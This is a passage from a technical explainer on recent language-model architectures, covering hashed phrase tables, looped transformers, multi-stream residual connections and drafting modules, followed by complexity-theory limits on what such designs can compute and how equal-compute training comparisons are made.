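Experts store knowledge in matrices, so recalling it always takes computation. Much of what a model recalls is fixed, such as names and stock phrases. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an earlier analysis of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model's representation of the last token corresponds to Wales the country. By the fourth layer it corresponds to a royal title, and only in the sixth does it correspond to the person. The model thus uses six layers of attention and feed-forward computation to retrieve something it could have looked up in a table.

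Their module, Engram, adds such a table. It works in three steps:

1. It treats tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens and puts each group through eight hash functions. A hash function turns any input into a number within a fixed range, and here the number picks a row in a table. There are about 10¹⁵ possible groups of three tokens, far too many for a row each, so some phrases share rows. But two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in all eight.
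3. It joins the rows into one vector, *e*, and checks how well that fits the token's current vector, *h*:

*α* = *σ*(Norm(*h*) · Norm(*W*_K *e*) / √*d*)

*W*_K is a learned matrix, *d* is the vector length, and *σ* maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The module multiplies a projection of *e* by *α*, applies a small smoothing step across neighboring tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream. *α* should be close to zero if the phrase means something else in this context or if the row mostly encodes a different phrase.

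DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main stack and another 196 billion in two Engram modules. The modules also look up groups of four tokens, and they no longer include the smoothing step because it added complexity for little gain. Each module has 24 tables of about 16 million rows, with 256 parameters per row. The model therefore reads 12,288 of the 196 billion parameters for each token.

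This second kind of sparsity has a practical advantage over experts. The router can't choose an expert until the token's vector reaches it, but the rows depend only on the text, so software can fetch them from a computer's ordinary memory while the chip is still working on an earlier layer. When Cheng and colleagues attached a 100-billion-parameter table to an 8-billion-parameter dense model in this way, the table slowed text generation by less than 3%.

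They also tested how to divide a fixed number of idle parameters between experts and tables. Loss was lowest with 20% to 25% in the tables and rose with a larger or smaller share. In a larger test, they removed 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer and used the 5.7 billion parameters for tables instead, keeping the total size and the compute per token the same. Loss fell only from 1.634 to 1.622, but the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, rose from 57.4 to 60.4. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, it rose from 50.9 to 55.9.

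It is surprising that tables of phrases would improve reasoning. The proposed explanation is that they free the early layers for other work. Consistent with this, the fifth layer of the Engram model most closely resembled about the twelfth layer of the ordinary one. With the tables switched off, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of facts, but 93% on a reading test. This suggests that the tables hold much of the model's factual knowledge, although removing a part that a model has trained with does some damage in itself. The benchmark gains come from one pair of models and are probably noisy. A version with three times as much memory reached a lower loss but did worse on HumanEval, a programming test.

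So far, many fewer models use phrase tables than experts. Besides V4.1 Flash, Raschka lists an experimental Qwen model from August 2026 with 51 billion parameters in such tables and Meituan's November model with about 135 billion.

### Running the same blocks again

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the general form of a looped transformer as

*h*₀ = *P*(*x*)

*h*ᵣ₊₁ = *F*(*h*ᵣ), for *r* = 0, …, *R* − 1

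prediction = *G*(*h*_R)

Here *P* stands for any blocks before the loop, *F* for the repeated part, and *G* for whatever comes after the loop. *F* uses the same parameters on each of its *R* passes, and the model makes all of these passes before it outputs the next token. The recurrent networks of the 1990s also reused their weights, but from one word to the next. In a looped transformer, attention still carries information between tokens.

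The idea is almost as old as the transformer. The Universal Transformer of 2018 repeated a single block. ALBERT, published soon afterward, shared parameters between layers mainly to make the model smaller. In 2025 and 2026 developers applied looping to general-purpose language models:

| Model | Blocks before the loop | Looped blocks | Blocks after | Distinct blocks | Block applications per token |
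|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters (2025) | 2 | 4, any number of passes | 2 | 8 | 132 with 32 passes |
| Ouro-Thinking, 2.6 billion | none | 48, four passes | none | 48 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | none | 22, two passes | none | 22 | 44 |
| NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter model (October 2026) | 8 | 20, two passes | 8 | 36 | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini, 26 billion (November 2026) | 6 | 12, three passes | 6 | 24 | 48 |

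Nanbeige4.2-3B, from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, is the simplest. Each token goes through its 22 blocks twice, with the same weights both times, for a total of 44 block applications. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that more than two passes brought only marginal improvement, slowed training substantially and made it less stable. It also reports that training with the loop from the start worked significantly better than converting a finished ordinary model into a looped one.

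ByteDance's Ouro goes much further, making four passes through 48 blocks. Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model, has a small core of four blocks between two initial and two final ones. On every pass, the core receives its own previous result and the output of the initial blocks, so the original input remains available however long the loop runs. The core joins the two vectors and projects them back to the normal length. The number of passes varied at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use.

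More passes make the model more accurate but slower. Le and colleagues report that on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, Huginn scored 58.5% with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. In a separate speed test, it wrote 726, 380 and 201 tokens per second at those settings. Raschka notes that extra passes improve its mathematics and programming results more than its HellaSwag score.

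Several designs loop only the middle of the stack, a layout that *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) describes as particularly effective. A plausible reason is that the first blocks turn raw tokens into the model's internal format and the last ones turn that format into predictions, while the middle blocks have the internal format as both input and output. If a model has *B* blocks and runs the middle *M* of them *L* times, each token passes through *B* + (*L* − 1)*M* blocks, counting repeats. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes repeating a whole group of blocks (A, B, C, A, B, C) from repeating each block before moving on (A, A, B, B, C, C). The two orders give the same depth but compute different things.

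Looping reached much larger models in late November 2026 with GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters.

### What a second pass saves and what it costs

The second pass gives Nanbeige the depth of a 44-block model, but compared with such a model it saves only stored weights. The table compares the released model with two hypothetical versions that have blocks of the same size. The operation counts exclude the output layer and the attention comparisons.

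| | 22 blocks, once | 22 blocks, twice | 44 distinct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored in the blocks | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Operations per token | 6 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Key-value cache per token | 88 KiB | 176 KiB | 176 KiB |
| Blocks in sequence | 22 | 44 | 44 |

For a looped model, the rule of 2 operations per active parameter applies each time the model uses a parameter. Inkling 2 Mini uses 3.4 billion different parameters for each token, but its three passes reuse some of them, bringing the total to 5.4 billion uses. Each token therefore takes about 10.8 billion operations instead of 6.8 billion.

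The cache doubles because the vectors that enter block 1 on the second pass differ from those on the first, so they produce different keys and values. The Nanbeige developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved its size, but the model performed consistently worse, and they released the version with separate caches. The extra memory matters on small devices, where a 3-billion-parameter model would naturally be used. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled peak attention memory on Apple computers. Processing the prompt in pieces let a machine with 32 GiB of memory handle 2.7 times as much text.

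Looping only part of a stack saves fewer parameters than looping all of it. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) gives layouts for models with 16 to 64 layers in which the middle layers run twice. These models store 56% to 58% as many block parameters as an ordinary model of the same depth.

A phone can gain more from looping than the operation count suggests, because fetching weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Le and colleagues describe a test of MobileLLM, a 125-million-parameter model with 30 layers, on an iPhone 13. Running each layer twice before moving to the next increased the time per run from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds, whereas a model with 60 distinct layers took 29.0. The increase was small because the phone could reuse the weights it had just fetched. Repeating the whole stack would lose this advantage unless all the weights fit in the chip's fast memory.

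Training doesn't benefit from repeated layers in the same way. The computer normally has to work backward through every pass to adjust the weights, and the adjustments from all the passes accumulate on the same weights, which can make training unstable. Huginn's developers limited this work by going back through at most the last eight passes.

Running 22 blocks twice is not equivalent to running 44 different ones, a point that *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) makes about its own four-layer loop. Distinct blocks can specialize in different steps, while a looped block uses the same matrices on every pass. Looping also doesn't let a model store more facts. In experiments Raschka describes, it barely changed how much a model could memorize but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. At equal training compute, the measured advantage of looping is modest.

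### Deciding when a token has had enough

A model that makes a fixed number of passes uses as much computation on the end of a common phrase as on the crucial step of a proof. The Universal Transformer can vary the number of passes by token. After each pass, a small learned function outputs a halting probability for every token, and the model adds it to that token's running total. The token stops when its total exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the token stops after the third pass. A maximum number of passes keeps the model from running indefinitely.

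Ouro has a similar learned exit, but it saves no computation in the released software, because the code runs all four passes before it selects which one supplies the output. Huginn can stop without a learned exit. It compares the next-token probabilities after successive passes and stops once they barely change.

Stopping early helps only if the unfinished vector already gives a decent prediction, which depends on training. Le and colleagues cite an experiment with a two-pass version of Google's Gemma in which the training loss included predictions after both passes. Raising the weight of the early prediction from 0.01 to 0.05 improved accuracy from 42.1% to 46.0% after one pass and from 52.4% to 52.6% after two. At a weight of 0.30, accuracy rose to 48.5% after one pass but fell to 52.2% after two.

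Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, uses a router like the one in a mixture of experts, except that it chooses how many times each token passes through the repeated layers. In one version, it assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start. The router works from the token's vector, which includes context, so the same word can get one pass in one sentence and three in another. In the other version, only the highest-scoring tokens continue after each pass. When the model is generating text, it can't compare a token's score with those of later tokens, so the router has to predict whether the token would have been among the highest-scoring.

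If tokens stop at different depths, some of the keys and values needed for attention are also missing. When one token stops after two passes and a later one reaches its fourth, the model has no fourth-pass keys and values for the earlier token. Huginn uses the earlier token's most recent ones instead. The version of Mixture-of-Recursions that keeps a separate cache for each pass leaves the earlier token out of the fourth-pass cache, which saves memory but means the later token can't attend to it on that pass.

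When tokens take different numbers of passes, parts of a chip also sit idle while it processes many conversations together. Le and colleagues report that a scheduler that fills these gaps with waiting tokens increased throughput by 30% to 53% in tests on Ouro and Huginn. But the tests replayed recorded stopping decisions, so they left out the overhead of making those decisions. These complications may explain why the looped models from 2026 in Raschka's gallery all use a fixed number of passes by default.

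### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the update as

*X* ← *B X* + *C F*(*A X*)

*X* has one row for each stream, and *F* is an attention step or a feed-forward network. *A* blends the streams into one input for *F*, *C* sets how much of the output each stream receives, and *B* mixes the streams with one another. The model computes *A*, *B* and *C* from the token's current streams. With a single stream and all three set to 1, the formula becomes the ordinary residual connection. *F* still processes one vector of the usual length, so the model can carry four times as much information between blocks with little extra computation.

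*B* can cause trouble because its effects multiply. V4.1 Flash has 40 blocks with two steps each, so a signal passes through 80 such matrices. If each enlarged the signal by 10%, it would grow about 2,000-fold, and if each shrank it by 10%, only 0.02% would remain. The signals that adjust the parameters during training pass backward through the matrices and can grow or shrink in the same way, so training can fail.

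DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, therefore restricts *B* to matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. For example, if two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and *B* has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the new values are 9.2 and 2.8. Because each row adds up to 1, every new value is a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest of them. Because each column also adds up to 1, the total stays at 12, so mixing can't make the signal as a whole fade away. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so both guarantees hold through any number of blocks. To get such a matrix, the model starts with positive numbers and alternately rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to almost exactly 1.

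The extra streams still have to move between the chip and its memory. In V4, each step moved the equivalent of 20 vectors per token. V4.1 Flash halves that amount by using the *A* from the previous step, which lets the chip mix the input and compute the next coefficients in a single pass. DeepSeek reports a negligible loss of quality.

The method spread quickly among Chinese developers after V4 appeared in April 2026. A GLM model from August and Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash from November use four-stream mHC, and Tencent's 770-billion-parameter models use a variant. Kimi K3 instead replaces the plain running total with attention residuals, which let a layer weigh the outputs of earlier groups of layers rather than just add them up.

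### Producing several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict tokens beyond the next one, usually with a small extra module on top of the main stack, which gives the model more to learn from each passage. DeepSeek V3 was trained together with such a module. The module can also speed up generation by drafting a few tokens, which the main model checks in a single pass, keeping those that come before the first error. By 2026 multi-token prediction was common in open models, including recent ones from Alibaba, NVIDIA, Ant Group and StepFun. In the second half of the year, some developers moved to separate drafting modules. DeepSeek left multi-token prediction out of V4.1 Flash's pretraining and afterward trained a three-block drafter, which proposes five tokens at a time, while keeping the main model frozen. A drafter of this kind makes the model faster but can't make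 it more capable. MiniMax's October model has one too, and Tencent replaced a 10-billion-parameter prediction module with a 3.3-billion-parameter drafter between August and November.

Diffusion models don't write one token at a time from left to right. A typical one starts with blank tokens, predicts them all at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and repeats the process for the rest. Each round can fill many positions, so a short answer may take far fewer rounds than it has tokens. But every position can attend to later ones, whose contents keep changing, so the model can't simply store keys and values as an ordinary transformer does. Many versions therefore write one block at a time, using diffusion within each block. Diffusion also runs the same network repeatedly, but Le and colleagues don't count it as looping. Diffusion models usually pass partly finished text from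 one round to the next, whereas a looped transformer passes on hidden vectors. Google demonstrated an experimental Gemini Diffusion in 2025, the startup Inception began to offer its Mercury models commercially, and Ant Group released an open model with 100 billion parameters. The approach remains niche, though, and none of the 2026 models in Raschka's gallery uses it.

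## What proofs say about which designs can compute what

Most of the changes described so far save memory or computation. Looping and the newer kinds of linear attention might also let a model solve problems that an ordinary transformer can't. Showing that a design can't solve a problem requires a proof that covers every possible setting of its weights, because a model that fails a benchmark might pass it after better training.

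These proofs concern inputs of growing length, because a large enough network could store all the answers for any single length. Theorists fix the model and ask whether some setting of its weights gives the right answer at every length. If no setting does, the model must fail on some inputs beyond some length, but the proof usually doesn't show what that length is.

### Five cups in a row

In one puzzle, five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them. The solver reads a list of swaps, such as cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and must work out where the ball ends up. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that several useful tasks contain this puzzle, including working out what the variables in a program hold and following a chess game from a list of starting and destination squares.

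With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With three or more, the order of the swaps also matters. The problem still reduces to a few rounds of counting for three or four cups, but not for five.

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources they need. Three of them matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of the input length.
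- NC¹ allows only gates with one or two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the input then adds a fixed number of layers.
- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input length.

Each class contains the one before it. The two-cup puzzle is in TC⁰, while the five-cup puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If a fixed number of layers could solve the five-cup puzzle, a fixed number could solve every problem in NC¹, and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P. Most of the limits below therefore depend on a conjecture.

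### The limit on a fixed stack

A transformer with a fixed number of blocks can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof converts the transformer into a circuit with majority gates. An attention step consists of products, sums and an average over all the tokens, and the circuit can compute each of these, as well as a feed-forward network, in a fixed number of layers. Stacking 61 blocks makes the circuit deeper, but its depth still doesn't grow with the length of the text. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no setting of the weights lets such a model follow five cups through any number of swaps and answer immediately.

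The result assumes that the number of bits in each of the model's numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This is fairly realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and real models mostly use 8 to 32 bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that with a fixed number of bits, the model is weaker still and can't average evenly over a long text. Unlimited precision, which no real computer has, would make the model much stronger.

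### What written working adds

A model can get around the limit by writing down where the ball is after each swap, so that each new token requires only one small update. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the benefit depends on how much the model writes. The table includes later refinements from Kolaitis and Sengupta.

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
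|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Any task that tracks a finite set of states, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² steps on a standard theoretical computer |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

The proof for the last two rows makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records how the head moved and what it wrote in one step. To find the symbol now under the head, the model adds up all the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what it wrote then. The tokens serve as the machine's memory, so the proof depends on attention that can find an exact earlier token. It doesn't apply to a model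 whose only memory has a fixed size.

The 2023 proof also idealizes the transformer slightly. It assumes that attention goes only to the tokens with the highest score and that each step can pick out part of a vector before normalizing it. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that closes part of this gap by showing that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also imitate any Turing machine if they can write without limit.

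However, the number of tokens generated can be impractically large. To decide whether a network has a path from one point to another, the 2023 construction generates a number of tokens that grows with the square of the input length. For a 10,000-token input, this would be on the order of 100 million tokens.

### What looping adds

A model can track the cups without following the swaps one at a time. Two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and two successive rearrangements also combine into one. The model can therefore combine 100 swaps into 50 rearrangements, then 25, and reach a single one after seven rounds. A million swaps take 20 rounds. The model can process all the pairs in a round at the same time, so each round needs only a few layers.

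Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this idea into a looped transformer. It repeats a group of eight layers ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times (log₂ *n* rounded up), then runs nine more layers. It needs 89 layers for 1,000 swaps, and the same weights work for every length. If each layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough.

The second formula also implies that some setting of the weights lets an ordinary transformer handle 64 swaps with 32 layers and about 262,000 with 80 layers. (The paper's figures, 107 and 440,000, ignore the rounding.) A deep model might therefore never receive a series of swaps long enough for the theoretical limit to matter.

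The same doubling works for paths through a network. Once the model has computed which pairs of points are connected by a path of at most four steps, one more round finds those connected by at most eight. This takes two layers per round plus 18 others, so 32 layers can handle a network of 128 points. But the construction also needs a blank token for every combination of three points, or about 2.1 million tokens for that small network.

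Widening a model is a poor substitute for making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if the size of its vectors or the number of blank tokens grows as a fixed power of the input length. The same limit applies to sparse experts, since they make a block wider without adding sequential steps.

A model can do more with log₂ *n* passes through a loop than with log₂ *n* written tokens, because each pass updates the vectors of all the tokens, while writing adds only one token at a time. Looping therefore saves sequential steps, but not necessarily total computation.

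The looped models described earlier don't have all the computational power these theorems describe. Nanbeige4.2-3B has a fixed depth of 44 blocks, so it has the same limit as any other fixed-depth transformer. Its second pass can only increase the problem length at which it starts to fail. Huginn comes closer because its number of passes is adjustable, but whoever runs it would have to increase that number for longer problems.

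Unless another widely held conjecture is false, a looped model whose number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can't solve the hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A long enough chain of thought can solve them, but a looped model would need many more passes to do the same. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped transformer can reproduce *m* steps of another transformer's chain of thought in *m* passes, with slightly more layers and *m* blank tokens. Hidden computation can therefore replace written reasoning in principle, but replacing a chain of 30,000 tokens would take 30,000 passes, and current looped models make between two and a few dozen.

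Saunshi and colleagues also tested how much a looped model loses by reusing its weights. They trained small models to solve artificial tasks without writing out intermediate steps. In one task, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter after it and repeats this 32 times. Another consists of chains of simple arithmetic.

| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Same depth, separate layers |
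|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 passes) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| Following 32 links between letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 passes) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 passes) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

On these tasks, nearly all the benefit comes from depth rather than from the extra weights. But the tasks suit looping unusually well, because each one repeats the same kind of step and requires no stored facts.

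### Memories that can and can't follow the cups

Merrill and colleagues proved that the best-known state-space models, S4 and Mamba, are not good at following the cups, even though they update their memory with every token. Both are limited to TC⁰, as transformers are. Mamba can only fade what is in its memory and add new content, and fading can't move the ball from one position to another.

The delta rule can, with a small change. Take two cups and let the memory be (1, 0), meaning that the ball is under the first. For a swap, the model uses the key *k* = (1, −1)/√2 and writes no new value. The rule then subtracts *β* times the part of the memory that lies along the key:

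(1, 0) − *β* · ½ (1, −1)

If *β* is 1, the usual maximum, the result is (½, ½), which no longer shows where the ball is. If *β* is 2, the result is (0, 1), which is exactly a swap. With *β* = 2, one layer can follow five cups through any number of swaps, with one update per swap.

According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), Grazzi and colleagues showed that linear designs of limited precision can't tell whether a number of swaps is odd or even unless their updates can reverse part of the memory. With several delta-rule updates in a row, these designs can track any system that has a finite number of states. A design called DeltaProduct therefore makes more than one update per token.

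*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter hybrid from the Allen Institute for AI that uses the larger range of *β*. The paper notes that Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot AI model, do not use it. The linear layers in those models save memory, but this proof gives no reason to expect them to follow the cups.

A hybrid can also solve problems that neither of its parts can solve alone. Suppose a program contains a long list of zeros and ones and five variables, each holding a position in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times and then asks for the entry at the first variable's position. A transformer can look up the entry but can't follow the swaps, while a fixed-size memory can follow the swaps but can't hold an arbitrarily long list. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of attention and the extended delta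 rule can do both, whichever kind of layer comes first. If it can also use enough blank tokens, it can solve every problem in NC¹.

When they trained small models on this task, the hybrid remained almost perfect at 128 swaps. A version with *β* limited to 1 scored 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The training examples sometimes revealed the variables' values partway through, which probably made the solution easier to learn.

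Designers could go further and use nonlinear updates, as the recurrent networks of the 1990s did. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) shows that nonlinear networks can solve still more problems. Under standard conjectures, however, they must take longer to process a text in parallel, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

### Counting what a fixed memory can hold

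The limit on recall needs no conjecture. A memory of *b* bits can be in only 2ᵇ different states. If there are more possible texts than states, some texts must leave the memory in the same state, and the model will then give the same answer for all of them. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, use this to show that a model with such a memory can copy a random text of *L* tokens, from a vocabulary of *D*, with a probability of at most

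2ᵇ / *D*ᴸ

To copy 100,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, it needs about 100,000 × log₂ 150,000, or 1.7 million bits. With ten fewer bits, it would succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts.

Real memories are larger than this. Each linear layer of Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads, each storing a 96 by 192 matrix. At 16 bits per number, one layer holds 8.8 million bits, enough in principle for about 515,000 random tokens. Ordinary text contains much less information per token than random tokens do. OpenAI gives a loss of 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with that loss could compress similar text to about 1.3 bits per token. The counting argument therefore doesn't explain why models with fixed-size memories have trouble with much shorter texts.

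The way they store the information is a better explanation. The 30 heads of an Olmo Hybrid layer use 96-dimensional keys, so together they can keep only 2,880 entries fully separate. Learning to use the memory is also hard. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, which contain at most about 1,400 bits. The best model with a fixed-size memory needed about 100 times as many examples as transformers did.

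A transformer can copy with just two blocks. It finds where its last few tokens occurred earlier and writes the token that came next. This fails only if the same group of tokens occurs twice. For 100,000 random tokens from the larger vocabulary, matching groups of three would fail fewer than three times in a million.

The counting limit doesn't apply to designs whose cache grows with the text, including hybrids. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash compresses its cache heavily but still stores 890 bytes per token, about 400 times the 17 bits needed to identify a random token. If it loses details, it does so because of how it compresses them, not because it lacks space.

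### Problems that need every pair

A growing memory isn't always enough, because some problems also take a lot of time. Suppose a model reads *n* short documents and has to find the two that are least alike. The obvious method compares every pair, which takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) proves that no method is fundamentally faster when *n* is large, even if each document is only a short list of keywords. The same is true of finding the two most similar documents, if the lists are somewhat longer.

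The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis. Roughly, this is the conjecture that for the hardest versions of a standard logic puzzle, no method is much faster than trying every combination. If it is true, a model whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length can't solve these document-comparison problems for large enough inputs, whatever its design. However, a single attention head with simple networks before and after it can check whether any two documents are more alike than a given threshold.

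This rules out models that use only linear attention or sliding windows, but few of the large models described earlier are built that way. Hybrids with full-attention layers still compare every pair of tokens, as does the indexer in DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Merging every 128 tokens into one entry divides the number of comparisons by 128, but that number still grows with the square of the length. These designs take enough time that the theorem doesn't rule them out, but it doesn't show that they can find the right pair of documents.

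### Whether training finds the solution

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this with a version of the five-cup puzzle in which each step rearranges several cups at once. They trained transformers of different sizes on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest series of steps that each could follow with at least 95% accuracy.

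Depth mattered about as much as the theory predicts. Doubling the length of the series took 4.8 more layers, compared with four in the proof. By the fitted line, 24 layers could follow about 300 steps, whereas the proof guarantees only 16. Training therefore produced a more efficient method than the one in the proof, although that method only had to be right 95% of the time. Width helped far less, since doubling it in a six-layer model extended the series by only about seven steps.

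These models were trained only on the puzzle. A language model's training text includes such problems only occasionally, and the model may learn a shortcut that works for short cases. Kolaitis and Sengupta say a central challenge for the field is to connect its results to the behavior of trained models.

Tools can make these limits irrelevant. A model that can run code doesn't have to follow a million swaps or compare a thousand documents internally, because it can write a short program to do it in seconds. This works only if the model recognizes the problem and can state it precisely. A program that tracks which characters know which secrets in a long novel is harder to write, so the model has to do more of the work itself, either in its hidden layers or by writing out its reasoning.

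## Training experiments at equal compute

Researchers train two models that differ in design, using the same amount of compute for each, and compare the results. These experiments measure how much text a model must read to learn a solution and whether the solution helps with ordinary language, which proofs don't show.

### What has to be equal

A fair comparison requires the same training text, tokenizer and test, as well as equal compute. Extra parameters and a larger cache help a model whatever its design, so researchers also have to match those, or at least report the difference.

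The choice of baseline matters when testing looped models. A model that runs all its layers twice will probably beat one that runs the same layers once, using half the compute, but it may lose to an ordinary model of equal depth, which has twice the weights. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looping by researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, lists eight earlier studies, none of which fully matched compute, parameters and cache size at once.

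Training settings also matter, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a small addition to attention, a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The model computes these numbers from the current token. The table gives the perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss, so lower is better) of 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters.

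| Learning rate | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.325 |

At the higher rate, the gate seems to lower the loss by 0.227, mainly because the ordinary model trains badly at that rate. When each design uses the better of its two rates, the difference is 0.018, about a twelfth as much.

The best settings also change with the length of training. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, therefore recommends a separate run for each compute budget, with its own learning rate and batch size (the amount of data per step), and uses only the loss at the end of each run. Developers normally reduce the learning rate toward the end, which lowers the loss considerably, so a long run has a higher loss at its halfway point than a run planned to end there. There is rarely enough compute to tune every run of a large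 model. *SMELT* used less compute by keeping the learning rate constant for most of each run and branching off at six points to reduce it, which gave results for six training lengths.

### From a lower loss to saved compute

As training compute *C* grows, the loss *L* usually follows a curve of this form:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*a*)

*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss, where *A* sets its size and *a* sets how quickly it falls as compute increases. Comparing the curves for an old and a new design gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is the ratio of the old design's compute to the new one's at equal loss.

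Suppose a new design lowers the reducible loss by 1% at every budget, and *a* is 0.05. The two designs have the same loss when

*C*_old^(−0.05) = 0.99 · *C*_new^(−0.05)

which gives *C*_old / *C*_new = (1/0.99)²⁰ ≈ 1.22. The old design needs about 22% more compute to make up for a 1% difference in loss. Doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 3.4%.

The value of *a* depends on how researchers treat *E*. If they set it to zero, the exponent is near 0.05, and if they estimate it from the data, it may be closer to 0.25. The two approaches can still give similar estimates of the gain. If the loss is 2.0, of which 1.6 is irreducible, a reduction of 0.02 is 1% of the total but 5% of the reducible part. With an exponent of 0.25, that 5% reduction is equivalent to using (1/0.95)⁴ ≈ 1.23 times as much compute, almost the same as before.

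JTok-M is a real case close to the first example. *Transformer 架构还能咋改* (张, 2026) reports that Yan Junchi of Shanghai Jiao Tong University described the method at a conference. It gives each token its own learned vectors and uses them to adjust the feed-forward networks. It lowered the loss of a mixture of experts by about 2.2% at every budget tested, and reached a given loss with 65% of the compute. This is a gain of 1.54, which implies an exponent of just over 0.05.

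If two designs have the same *E* and *a*, the gain is the same at every scale. If their exponents differ, it changes:

gain = (*A*_old / *A*_new)^(1/*a*_old) · *C*^(*a*_new/*a*_old − 1)

Here *C* is the compute of the new design. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, and if it has the smaller one, the gain shrinks and eventually becomes a loss. For a laboratory that trains at thousands of times the scale of the experiments, how the gain changes with compute matters more than the gain at any one scale. Gains from changes other than architecture can also vary irregularly with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that the benefit of a better balance between model size and training data first shrinks with scale and then grows.

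### Two early warnings

By 2021 researchers had published dozens of proposed improvements to the transformer. That year, Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many of them in one codebase and tested them under the same conditions. Most made no meaningful difference. The exceptions were mainly small changes or ones first developed in that codebase, which suggests that some published gains had depended on details of the original software or settings. Mixtures of experts and gated feed-forward networks were among those that helped, and both are now standard.

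In 2022 Tay and colleagues, also at Google, trained ten designs at a range of sizes. The designs included the Universal Transformer, which runs the same layer repeatedly in a loop, and several replacements for attention that need less compute. The best design at one size was often not the best at another. A developer who compares designs only at a small size could therefore choose the wrong one for a large model, even if the comparison is fair.

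### Hybrid models against ordinary attention

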